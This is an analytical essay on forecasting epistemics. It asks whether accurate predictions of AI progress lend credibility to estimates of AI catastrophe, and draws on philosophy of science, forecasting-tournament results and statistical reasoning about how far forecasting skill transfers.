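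John Maynard Keynes thought that a lucky guess is no better for having come first, and that early predictions seem better only because the people who make them usually have independent reasons for them. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, give another explanation. Someone who already has the data may overfit it, which means building a theory that matches random noise along with the real pattern. They suggest that accommodation, or fitting a theory to known data, is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting.

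Their approach draws on a formula from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how accurately a model will predict new data:

estimated accuracy = log(probability that the model's best-fitting version gives to the data) − number of adjustable parameters

Suppose one model of AI progress has two adjustable parameters and a log probability of −20, while another has eight and a log probability of −16. Their estimated accuracies are −22 and −24, so the simpler model should predict better even though it fits the past less well.

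In Hitchcock and Sober's example, Penny Predictor builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator builds hers from all of it. If we can't see the theories, Penny's success is a sign that she didn't overfit. If the two theories are the same, or if we can calculate and compare their scores, it no longer matters which of them made predictions. A track record is therefore most useful to people who can't assess the arguments directly, which is most people's position on AI catastrophe.

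But Penny's success is evidence about the theory she used to make the predictions. If a forecaster predicted benchmark scores from a trend in computing power, but fears catastrophe because of a separate theory about machines' goals, the accuracy of the predictions doesn't show whether the second theory is overfitted. Theories of catastrophe run a high risk of overfitting because they have many adjustable assumptions and little data to test them against. A pessimist can say that a new model is hiding its aims when it behaves well, and a sceptic can dismiss bad behaviour in a test by saying that the test was artificial. Either may be right, but both have adjusted their theory after seeing the result.

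John Worrall, another philosopher in this debate, gives an example that closely fits some of these arguments. If light is a wave, an experiment with two slits can reveal the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp. The measurement fills in a missing number in the wave theory, but it supports this more detailed version only if there is independent evidence that light is a wave. Similarly, someone who already believes that advanced AI would escape human control can use fast progress to move the expected date earlier, but the new date isn't evidence that AI would escape.

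Eric Barnes gives the forecaster more credit, arguing that a successful prediction also confirms the background beliefs that led the person to make it. On this account, Dmitri Mendeleev's successful predictions from the periodic table gave other chemists a reason to trust his scientific and methodological beliefs, which they didn't get from the already known facts that he had built the table to fit. If a forecaster expected fast AI progress because they take simple trends seriously even when the result sounds absurd, their success is evidence for that habit, which they can also use on other questions. It is not evidence for beliefs that played no part in the prediction.

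### Fresnel's light waves and the parts that did the work

In the early nineteenth century the physicist Augustin Fresnel described light as waves in the ether, an invisible substance thought to fill space. His theory implied that a bright spot should appear at the centre of a round disc's shadow, and an experiment confirmed it. Physicists later abandoned the ether. This is awkward for scientific realists, who believe that a theory's success is good evidence that it is at least approximately true.

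The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos answer that only the parts of a theory that produced its success deserve the credit. Kitcher thinks the ether was dispensable. He first called dispensable parts "presuppositional posits" and later, according to Matthias Egg, "idle wheels". Psillos thinks the ether was important to the theory as the carrier of light waves, but that the electromagnetic field of later physics fits the same basic description. Physicists were wrong about the ether's mechanical make-up, which Psillos says the theory did not need.

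Kyle Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, objects that physicists at the time considered and explicitly rejected the idea that the ether could carry light without being a mechanical medium. If the people who understood the theory best couldn't tell which of their beliefs were essential, we may be no better at telling which of ours are. Kitcher concedes that present-day science may contain unrecognised dispensable parts, but Egg reports that this does not bother Kitcher. Another difficulty is that false assumptions sometimes produce impressive predictions, as critics of realism say happened when astronomers predicted Neptune's existence and position.

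Kitcher's and Psillos's idea suggests a test for AI forecasters. A belief earns credit for a correct prediction only if the prediction would not follow without it. Someone who correctly predicted that language models would keep improving needed to believe that larger models perform better and that companies would pay for them, but not that advanced AI would be hard to control. By this test, the belief about control earns no credit. An optimist who made the same prediction from the same trends would earn as much credit, and believers in scaling do disagree widely about risk.

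Stanford's objection applies here too, because a forecaster's admirers can look back and decide that whatever came true was the core of the view and whatever failed was a detail. Arguments published beforehand give some protection, since readers can check which reasons the forecaster gave for each prediction. Readers can also look for deeper connections between beliefs that the simple test misses. For example, someone might have expected scaling to work because they thought that powerful abilities emerge from training without anyone designing them. The same thought could lead them to expect unwanted goals to emerge too. The success of scaling would then lend some support to the fear, but less than it lends to the belief about abilities, because abilities could emerge without unwanted goals.

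### The premises of each forecast

The table below lists the beliefs needed to forecast fast scaling and those needed to forecast a catastrophic loss of human control over AI in the next few decades.

| Premise | Fast scaling | Catastrophe | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models with more computing power and data keep gaining general abilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Companies or governments keep paying for larger training runs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
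| No obstacle halts progress around the human level | For forecasts of AGI and beyond | Yes | Mostly |
| Society has little time to prepare | Follows from the forecast | Makes catastrophe more likely | Yes |
| Advanced systems pursue goals over long periods | For forecasts about AI agents | Yes | Partly |
| Training fails to give systems the goals their developers intended | No | Yes | No |
| Developers use such systems anyway | No | Yes | No |
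| Nobody contains the failure before it becomes global | No | Yes | No |

Predicting a catastrophe through deliberate misuse requires different premises. If terrorists used AI to create a pathogen, the AI might be doing exactly what its users intended, and the important premises would be about who has access to it and how good the defences are. Those aren't part of a scaling forecast either.

### Arguments for and against transfer

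The shared premises matter a great deal if they were the reason for someone's low estimate. Many people dismissed AI catastrophe because they thought that sufficiently capable systems were impossible or a century away. Fast progress removes their main argument, so they need a new argument to keep the same estimate. Someone who expected AGI in 2100 could also assume that researchers would have decades to make it safe, but they can't assume this if it may arrive in 2035. A forecaster who was right about speed was therefore right about something that affects the risk of catastrophe if AGI is built.

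The argument from shared method also applies to premises that the two forecasts don't share. In the Slate Star Codex post *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015), Scott Alexander suggests, half joking, that someone who knows no economics could choose an economist by looking for those who believed that people had settled the Americas before the Clovis culture when that was still a fringe idea. He reasons that these economists have shown they can pick out the truth from competing claims. Roger White similarly compares a theorist to an archer. A hit that the theorist did not engineer after the fact is evidence of good aim, which should help with other targets. In AI, many people rejected both fast progress and catastrophe because they sounded like science fiction. Forecasters who followed the trend even though its conclusion seemed strange avoided a mistake that could have misled them on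 both questions.

Scaling forecasters could plot AI performance against computing power and extend the line. There is no such trend for the difficulty of alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, or for how well institutions respond to a danger they have never faced, so a habit of trusting trends is little help in predicting either. Both questions are separate from how fast AI improves, and better AI could push the answers either way, since it might make systems harder to control but also speed up safety research.

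A general leaning towards dramatic forecasts would also explain why someone foresaw fast AI progress, just as recklessness explains many correct predictions of an economic boom. Their fear of catastrophe would then come from the same leaning, and their correct predictions would be no evidence that the fear is justified. Alexander's method has the same weakness, because an economist who believes every fringe theory would also have been right about the early settlers.

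### An observation that would separate the two cases

More questions about AI capabilities can't settle this if most of them continue to have dramatic answers. Researchers would need to ask the same people about the premises that a scaling forecast leaves out. They could ask, for example:

- whether a method for controlling small models will still work on much larger ones
- whether a company will delay a release after its own tests find a danger
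- whether a government will pass a binding law by a given date

Some of the answers would have to turn out undramatic, or a person who always expects drama would do well again.

Suppose forecasters answer ten yes-or-no questions about capabilities, eight of which turn out to have the dramatic answer, and ten about control and institutions, only three of which do. Three kinds of forecaster would get the same score on the capability questions and different scores on the rest:

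| Forecaster | Capability questions right | Control and institution questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Has good judgement on both subjects (right 80% of the time) | 8 | 8 |
| Has good judgement on capabilities only, and guesses on the rest | 8 | 5 |
| Always gives the dramatic answer | 8 | 3 |

The first two rows are averages. Ten questions are too few to judge any one person, since a guesser would get eight or more right about 5% of the time, but the pattern across a large group would be clearer. If the people who foresaw fast progress also did better than their critics on control and institutions, including on the questions with reassuring answers, their estimates of catastrophe should get extra weight. If their advantage disappeared, or held only on questions with alarming answers, their record on capabilities should count for little or nothing on risk. The best scores on control and institutions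 might also come mostly from people who believe in scaling but think catastrophe is unlikely, in which case a good record would be a reason for lower estimates of catastrophe.

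## Whether forecasting skill carries over between subjects and time spans

Researchers outside AI, mostly in politics and economics, have measured how far accuracy on some questions predicts accuracy on others. Accuracy should carry over most easily when the questions change but the subject and time span stay the same. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers studied that case in a US intelligence agency's four-year forecasting tournament, which had more than 400 questions. According to Slate Star Codex, the correlation between people's accuracy in one year and the next was 0.65, and about 70% of the first year's superforecasters kept that status in the second.

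Some people really are better at forecasting, since the correlation between the two years would have been close to zero if the first year's results had been pure luck. But with a correlation of 0.65, someone two standard deviations above average in the first year should on average be only 1.3 above it in the second. About a third of the apparent advantage disappears even though the questions are of the same kind and only a year has passed. The advantage would normally shrink more with a new subject or a much longer time span.

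### Specialists and outsiders

Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) compared specialists' forecasts inside and outside their own fields, mostly for one, three and five years ahead. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) summarises the results. Specialists struggled to forecast better in their own fields than people from other fields did. They also struggled to beat a simple extrapolation from past frequencies when forecasting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Tetlock and colleagues add that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did, since the book never showed that the experts' forecasts were no better than chance.

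In two more recent forecasting tournaments, social scientists were on average no more accurate than members of the general public, UCLA Anderson Review reports. The tournaments encouraged the social scientists to use data and to keep forecasting every month for a year.

These results are mildly reassuring for people who forecast outside their field, because they seem to lose little accuracy by not being specialists. But the results are not evidence that specialists' skill transfers to other fields. If specialist knowledge added little to accuracy even in the specialists' own field, they had little advantage to transfer.

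Past accuracy on a very similar problem can be a better guide than credentials. In an experiment on motivation, 208 academic experts predicted how 15 treatments, such as small payments, would affect people's scores on a tedious task. The average expert was off by 169 points. Slate Star Codex Abridged describes the experts' advantage over undergraduates as statistically significant but hardly overwhelming. Averaging five undergraduates' forecasts reduced the error to 115 points, compared with 114 for five experts.

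The researchers also told forecasters how people had scored when paid one cent and ten cents, and asked them to predict the score for four cents. Once the researchers accounted for how well someone had done on that question, knowing whether the person was an expert helped little in predicting the accuracy of their other forecasts. This supports trusting people for their record more than for their titles. However, the four-cent question was about the same task, in the same experiment, as the other forecasts.

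### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Studies of long-range accuracy are rare, partly because old forecasts are hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that long-range forecasts often concern technologies or circumstances that are hard to describe precisely in advance. Tetlock avoided this problem by asking for probabilities of well-defined events. He collected forecasts from 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997, and scored them in 2022.

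The forecasters estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. Tetlock chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave forecasters a reasonable chance of being right over long periods. Four people in 1988 and eleven in 1997 counted as experts on nuclear proliferation, and nine in 1997 counted as experts on borders. The table gives averages over all the time spans.

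| | Experts on the subject | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation: Brier score | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Nuclear proliferation: share of forecasts above 50% that failed | 23% | 45% |
| Borders: Brier score | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Borders: share of forecasts above 50% that failed | 24% | 27% |

The experts were clearly better on proliferation, with an effect size of 0.40, meaning that the average gap between the groups was 0.4 times the standard deviation of the gaps on individual questions. On borders the experts' scores were slightly worse, but the effect size was 0.08, too small to distinguish from chance. Errors also grew 2.5 times as fast with time on borders as on proliferation.

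The proliferation result rests on few events, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. The statistical test also treats forecasts about the same country over 5, 10 and 25 years as separate pieces of evidence. The forecasters spent only about a minute on each country and gave probabilities in steps of ten percentage points. Even so, the study is some evidence that forecasting 25 years ahead is possible. It also suggests that expertise helps on only some long-range questions.

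A country that wants a nuclear bomb needs reactors or centrifuges, uranium and years of work, and experts can watch for all of them. Border changes depend more on wars, negotiations and the collapse of governments. Forecasting AI capabilities is somewhat like forecasting nuclear proliferation, since companies need chips, electricity and money long before they can train a larger model. Forecasting an AI catastrophe is more like forecasting border changes, because a catastrophe would also depend on how companies, governments and perhaps attackers behaved.

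### From nuclear weapons to nuclear war

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Predicting which countries will get nuclear weapons relates to predicting whether anyone will use them much as predicting AI capabilities relates to predicting AI catastrophe.

Forecasters who expected more nuclear proliferation did not tend to expect more nuclear war, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.15 across all time spans. Their opinions of nuclear deterrence were much more closely related to their estimates of war. Those who thought deterrence was robust gave lower chances of war, with correlations from −0.55 for the next ten years to −0.77 for the next hundred. Their estimates of war apparently came from a theory about how governments behave in a crisis, and a good record of predicting proliferation would be little evidence for that theory.

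The proliferation experts did score better on nuclear war, but by giving lower probabilities to an event that didn't happen. Their Brier scores for the first 10 and 25 years averaged 0.01, against 0.06 for the others. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, they would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that a sudden disaster will ruin the best forecasters' reputations if they were more dismissive of it than everyone else.

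The experts' better record makes no difference for the longest time spans, because the two groups agree on those. The table compares their average estimates with the figures implied by holding the risk per year constant at the level in their ten-year estimate. Under that assumption, if p is the risk over ten years, the risk over T years is 1 − (1 − p)^(T/10).

| Years ahead | Proliferation experts | Experts, at constant risk | Other forecasters | Others, at constant risk |
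|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The experts' estimates roughly fit a constant yearly risk. The others' estimates rise much too slowly to fit one, so either they expected the danger to fall steeply after the first decade or they didn't adjust enough for the extra time. Tetlock and colleagues also found under-adjustment in the proliferation and border forecasts, though the proliferation experts showed less of it. The comparison is approximate, because averages of many people's estimates may not fit a constant yearly risk even when each person's estimates do.

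*How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) calls a set of judgements coherent if it obeys the rules of probability, and correspondent if it agrees with the facts. Readers can already check forecasts of AI catastrophe for coherence, but not yet for correspondence. For example, a forecaster who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2035 and 11% by 2100 must think that the danger will be almost over by 2035. There may be a good argument for that, perhaps that humanity will either lose control of AI early or learn to keep it, but the forecaster should be able to state the argument. Coherence is only a minimum requirement, since someone who says 0% for every date is also coherent.

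### Why correct extreme calls can signal poor judgement

Denrell and Fang's finding that correct extreme predictions can count against a forecaster is based partly on the *Wall Street Journal*'s regular survey of about 50 economists. According to FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011), they used predictions from July 2002 to July 2005. They defined an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction, and compared each economist's success at predicting such outcomes with their overall accuracy.

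In *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) reports that the economist with the most correct extreme forecasts, six in all, had the worst record in the group, missing by 41.5% on average while the others missed by 17.4%. Denrell also cites Sung Won Sohn, one of the few to foresee a rise in inflation. Sohn credited a visit to a Californian company that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous rounds of the survey, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

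Overreacting to real signals can distort a forecaster's record, as random guessing did for the reckless economists in the earlier example. Suppose that economic growth varies around its normal level with a standard deviation of 1, and that each forecaster sees a signal equal to growth's deviation from normal plus a random error with the same standard deviation. On average, half of any unusual signal is error, so the best forecast is half the signal. A reckless forecaster who takes the signal at face value has twice the average squared error of a careful one who halves it.

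Suppose growth comes out at 2.5, an exceptional boom. The reckless forecaster has a 69% chance of having predicted growth above 2, compared with 7% for the careful one. But the reckless forecaster predicts growth above 2 in about 8% of years, while growth actually exceeds 2 in only about 2% of years.

A critic writing for Daily Speculations notes that the correlation between success at extreme calls and average error was 0.53 across the whole survey. The critic objects that this is partly automatic, because economists who often stray far from the consensus will catch more surprises and also miss by more when nothing surprising happens. That is true, but it is also why they shouldn't be judged by the surprises they caught. The critic's complaint that Denrell and Fang used only three years of data is more serious, because a fairly calm period would favour economists who stayed close to the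 average.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) found the same problem in a simulation, so the result does not depend on any particular period. The simulation compared a forecast that made the best possible use of the available information with a deliberately bad one that always added 2.5 to it. Over 10,000 cases, the good forecast missed by 0.64 on average and the bad one by 2.51. But among only the highest 5% of outcomes, the bad forecast was more accurate, missing by 1.16 on average, compared with 1.35 for the good one.

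Lerch and colleagues conclude that always predicting calamity is a worthwhile strategy if people judge forecasters only after a calamity. This bias disappears when researchers group cases by what the forecaster predicted instead of by what happened. For AI, that means starting with a person's dramatic predictions rather than with the surprising progress of recent years.

How far Denrell and Fang's result applies to AI depends on what a person predicted. Denrell thinks that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to reflect luck than skill, but only in areas where luck plays a large part, such as trading shares. He contrasts these with sprinting, where nobody reaches an Olympic final by chance. AI progress has been a fairly steady trend over more than a decade, rather than a single surprise like a jump in inflation. The result therefore applies less to someone who published numerical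 forecasts from that trend and was roughly right each year, which the model's reckless forecaster could not keep up, than to someone who announced that a breakthrough was near and was eventually right.

A forecaster's reasons can also help distinguish skill from luck. FT Alphaville makes this point about the economist Nouriel Roubini, who became famous for warning of the 2008 financial crisis. In a 2006 speech to the International Monetary Fund, he explained how a collapse in house prices could spread through the financial system, which would have been useful even if the recession had turned out mild.

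### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

Roger Cooke's "classical model" avoids relying on famous predictions by giving all the experts the same test. Researchers have used it for volcanic hazards, public health and aviation safety, among other subjects, and Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe its role during the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. A typical study goes as follows:

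1. The organisers write test questions whose answers they know, or will soon know, but the experts don't. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, specifies that the questions come from the experts' own field.
2. For each question, every expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the low figure, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the high one.
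3. The organisers score each expert's statistical accuracy, which is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance.
4. They also score how informative the expert is. Narrow ranges score better, so nobody can win by giving ranges wide enough to contain almost anything.
5. They multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight, usually dropping experts whose accuracy is too low, and use the weights to combine answers to the questions they really care about.

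The accuracy score penalizes overconfidence heavily. On 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should expect one true value below the low figure, nine between the low and middle figures, nine between the middle and high figures, and one above the high figure. An expert with that result scores 1. If five true values fall in each of the four places instead, half of them are outside the expert's 90% range. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 7,000 attempts, so the overconfident expert scores about 0.00014 and has almost no influence on the result.

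*Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* (Colson and Cooke) reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies between 2006 and March 2015 were statistically accurate. Overall, weighting experts by performance gave more accurate and more informative combined answers than weighting them equally. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) finds that performance weights did better in all but one of the 33 studies.

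That last comparison is "in-sample", meaning it used the same test questions to set the weights and to check them. This gives performance weights an unfair advantage. A true out-of-sample check would use the questions the experts were hired to answer, but Colson and Cooke say this is rarely possible. Researchers therefore use some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. A good result shows that skill carries over from some test questions to others in the same field, but the organisers still have to assume that it carries over to the real questions.

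That assumption is reasonable if the test questions closely resemble the real one, as when a volcanologist answers questions about one eruption before forecasting another. AI benchmarks resemble AI catastrophe much less. An AI system attempts a benchmark under controlled conditions, and the score doesn't depend on whether anyone misuses the system, notices a fault or shuts it down. Benchmarks would make good test questions for forecasting next year's AI systems, and perhaps AGI.

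*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) suggests choosing short-run questions that correlate highly with the long-run outcome but weakly with one another, so that each adds new information. Benchmarks do badly on the second requirement because their scores tend to rise together, and nobody knows how well those scores correlate with the long-run outcome. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also notes that AI systems often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of release, after which the scores no longer separate good forecasters from bad ones.

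### From capability to harm, and from one year to decades

Of the forecasts in these studies, the nuclear ones come closest to testing whether skill at forecasting a capability carries over to forecasting harm, and they give little support for the idea. Whether forecasters expected the weapons to spread was almost unrelated to whether they expected a war. The proliferation experts scored better on war because of a single outcome, that no war happened, and they would have scored worse if one had. The same small group of forecasters also included border specialists, who had no advantage in their own subject. Skill at forecasting AI capabilities may still help a little with forecasting risk, but these studies don't justify assuming that it helps much.

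There is better evidence that forecasting skill carries over between time spans when the subject stays the same. The proliferation experts kept an advantage for as long as 25 years, on a question with slow and visible causes. By analogy, someone who has been right about AI progress each year may well be worth listening to about AI in 2035, if progress still depends mainly on computing power and money. The analogy would weaken if AI began to do most of the research, because the old trend might then no longer predict progress.

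A forecast of catastrophe by 2100 differs from a forecast of next year's AI capabilities in both subject and time span. Suppose that accuracy on next year's capabilities had the superforecasters' year-to-year correlation of 0.65, and that each difference halved the correlation. The correlation between accuracy on capabilities and accuracy on long-range catastrophe would then be about 0.16. Someone two standard deviations above average on capabilities would be expected to be only about 0.3 above average on catastrophe, or around the 63rd percentile. The halving is a guess, and the true correlation could be close to zero or somewhat higher than 0.16, but nothing in these studies suggests that it is close to 1.

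Good short-run forecasters could be more useful if people asked them about shorter time spans. Karger and colleagues expect the most valuable contributors to be people who update their beliefs quickly and guide small, timely policy changes, more than visionaries who see far ahead. Someone with an excellent record on next year's AI systems could warn a government that a dangerous capability was about to arrive without estimating the chance of extinction by 2100.

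## The tournament that compared short-run accuracy with extinction estimates

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, asked professional forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by the end of June each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. They expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022. It rose to 50.3%, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

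The new record came out on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast would have been slightly too high instead of far too low. But another forecast, with a later deadline, also underestimated progress on MATH. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for it from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. The group gave only about a 25% chance that the best score would be above 50.3% even in 2026. Steinhardt suspects that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

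The forecasters also expected a top score of 57% on MMLU, where the best system reached 68%, and they somewhat underestimated progress on a video recognition benchmark. They overestimated progress on the fourth benchmark, which measures how well image classifiers withstand pictures altered to fool them. That benchmark is the most relevant to safety, and raising every forecast would have made the forecast for it less accurate.

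In the second year, AI experts did better than superforecasters. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) ranks the public forecasting site Metaculus and Steinhardt's own forecasts roughly equal first, followed by the AI experts, the superforecasters and, last, Hypermind. The experts and superforecasters took part in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the olympiad and extinction forecasts. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, close to the middle of the range Steinhardt had predicted.

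The tournament's questions covered 2024 and 2030 but not 2023, so Steinhardt used Metaculus's latest forecast for 2024 as a stand-in for the truth. The superforecasters had named a MATH score that they thought AI had only a 5% chance of beating in 2024. Metaculus put that chance at 25%, and gave AI a 15% chance of beating the experts' equivalent score. On MMLU, Metaculus's figures were 50% for the superforecasters' score and 30% for the experts'. The ranking of the two groups depends on how far each was from Metaculus's forecast, and later results could have shown that forecast to be wrong.

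Some of the experts' advantage may also have come from learning about new results sooner. In the tournament's first stage, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that MATH scores would pass 55% in 2024, apparently because many had not taken into account the model that had just reached 50%. One person who took part in both projects declined to forecast MMLU because they had known GPT-4's score months before the public did. Such early access helps with forecasting next year's benchmarks but is much less useful for judging the chance of extinction by 2100.

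### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. It wanted to learn whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether those who were more accurate on short-run questions held particular beliefs about long-run risks. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risk with the institute. Eighty-nine superforecasters completed a survey before the tournament began, so accounts that swap the two figures can't be right.

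The superforecasters earned that label in a 2015 study or were top performers in later tournaments run by Good Judgment. The institute found experts by advertising and by approaching university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts weren't a representative sample of their professions. They came from several fields, and only 14 specialised in biological risk, eight of whom were graduate students.

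Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then joined online groups of only superforecasters or only experts, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). In later stages, superforecasters and experts met and tried to change each other's minds. Each team wrote a shared page with the best argument for its median forecast, the arguments for higher and lower forecasts, and the main disagreements.

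The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive explanations. For long-range questions they used reciprocal scoring, offering bonuses to people who predicted other participants' forecasts well and wrote persuasive explanations. *The Returns to Science* counts 59 questions in the tournament, while the institute counts 172, probably because many of the 59 asked about more than one date.

Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the project, and 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, one participant remembered teammates as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.

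The table gives median estimates of the chance that each cause would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100.

| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Natural or engineered pathogens | 0.012% | 1.01% |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% |

The first three rows use specialists in each subject, and only seven pathogen specialists answered the final survey on pathogens. The last row uses all the experts. The groups' estimates were closer for a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's people within five years. Superforecasters gave this a 9% chance by 2100, and experts gave it 20%.

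People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to do so for pathogens and nuclear weapons. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, suggests that the cause may be a general belief about how fragile the world is or how well regulators respond. If so, part of a person's estimate for AI has little to do with AI, and a good record of predicting AI progress is no evidence that this part is right.

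Months of discussion changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this hard to explain if participants were carefully updating on evidence. They find it easier to explain if people look for support for what they already believe when they won't soon be proved wrong. They also report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. That pattern fits this explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable than it would be by 2024.

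### The 38 questions with answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. They covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Both groups had underestimated AI progress on the olympiad and the three benchmarks, and the superforecasters had underestimated it by more.

Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, as the figures for 2024 from the Forecasting Research Institute show.

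| | Actual | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

The superforecasters overestimated carbon capture by a factor of 32 and the experts by a factor of 60. In both fields the specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The AI and climate specialists were mostly different people, so this doesn't show that any individual expects too much of every technology. But people who choose to work on a technology may tend to expect a lot from it, and in AI this tendency may just have happened to match events.

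Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and was not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation. Many people foresaw fast AI progress by extending trends, so the result somewhat supports their method. However, the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely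 events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly. People who expect little to change do well on such questions, whether or not they could recognise a real danger.

### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The institute then compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were close to zero for every risk, and none was statistically significant. The institute also split participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates of risk by 2100. The more accurate groups did not consistently give higher or lower estimates.

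In this tournament, forecasters' accuracy up to 2025 was almost unrelated to how likely they thought extinction was. This makes it hard to settle the argument by pointing to the best forecasters, though superforecasters' low estimates and the warnings of people who foresaw AI progress are both sometimes treated as the verdict of people with proven skill.

But the institute measured the correlation between short-run accuracy and extinction estimates, whereas ρ is the correlation between accuracy on one subject and accuracy on another. Nobody can yet measure accuracy on extinction. Suppose the true risk is near the middle of the participants' estimates, and good short-run forecasters come closer to it. Poor forecasters will then err in both directions, so short-run accuracy won't correlate with how high an estimate is, even though skill has carried over. Good forecasters' estimates would, however,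 lie closer together.

If skill at short-run forecasting carries over to estimating extinction risk, good forecasters should give lower estimates than poor ones when the true risk is far below most estimates, and higher ones when it is far above. The tournament found neither pattern. This is evidence against both skill carrying over strongly and the true risk being well outside the usual range of opinion at the same time, but it doesn't rule out that skill carries over.

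### How large a relationship could go unnoticed

With n participants, a correlation usually has to be larger than about 1.96 ÷ √n to be statistically significant, which is 0.15 for 169 people. If the true correlation were exactly 0.15, a study of this size would have about a 50% chance of finding a significant result. The true correlation would need to be about 0.21 to raise that chance to 80%. Not everyone answered every question. Among the 29 domain experts who estimated the chance of extinction from AI, only a correlation above about 0.37 would be significant.

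Noise makes a real relationship look weaker:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the accuracy score × reliability of the risk estimate)

Reliability here is the share of the variation between people that reflects a lasting difference rather than chance. Accuracy scores from 38 questions depend heavily on luck, particularly since many questions were optional. Estimates of tiny probabilities are also unstable. When the institute surveyed the public, asking about extinction in odds instead of percentages lowered the estimates about a millionfold. An institute employee, replying to comments on the announcement, thought the effect would be smaller for experts and superforecasters, but the tournament did not test this.

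If half the variation in accuracy scores reflected skill, and 80% of the variation in risk estimates reflected settled beliefs, the multiplier would be √(0.5 × 0.8), or 0.63. A true correlation of 0.24 would then appear as 0.15. One of 0.5 would appear as 0.32, which the tournament would almost certainly have detected. Under these assumptions, the tournament could have missed a weak relationship between general forecasting accuracy and beliefs about risk, but a strong one is unlikely.

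The result is much less informative about accuracy on AI, because few of the 38 questions concerned it. Suppose only the four benchmark questions were about AI, every question counted equally, and accuracy on those four had a correlation of 0.4 with fear of extinction from AI, while accuracy on the other 34 had none. If success on each question were independent of success on the others, the correlation for the whole score would be 0.4 × √(4 ÷ 38), or 0.13, which is too small to reach significance. If the four AI scores always moved together, they would affect the total more, and the correlation would be about 0.23, which the study would probably have detected. The study could therefore have missed a moderate correlation between accuracy on AI and worry about it, though that would have taken some bad luck.

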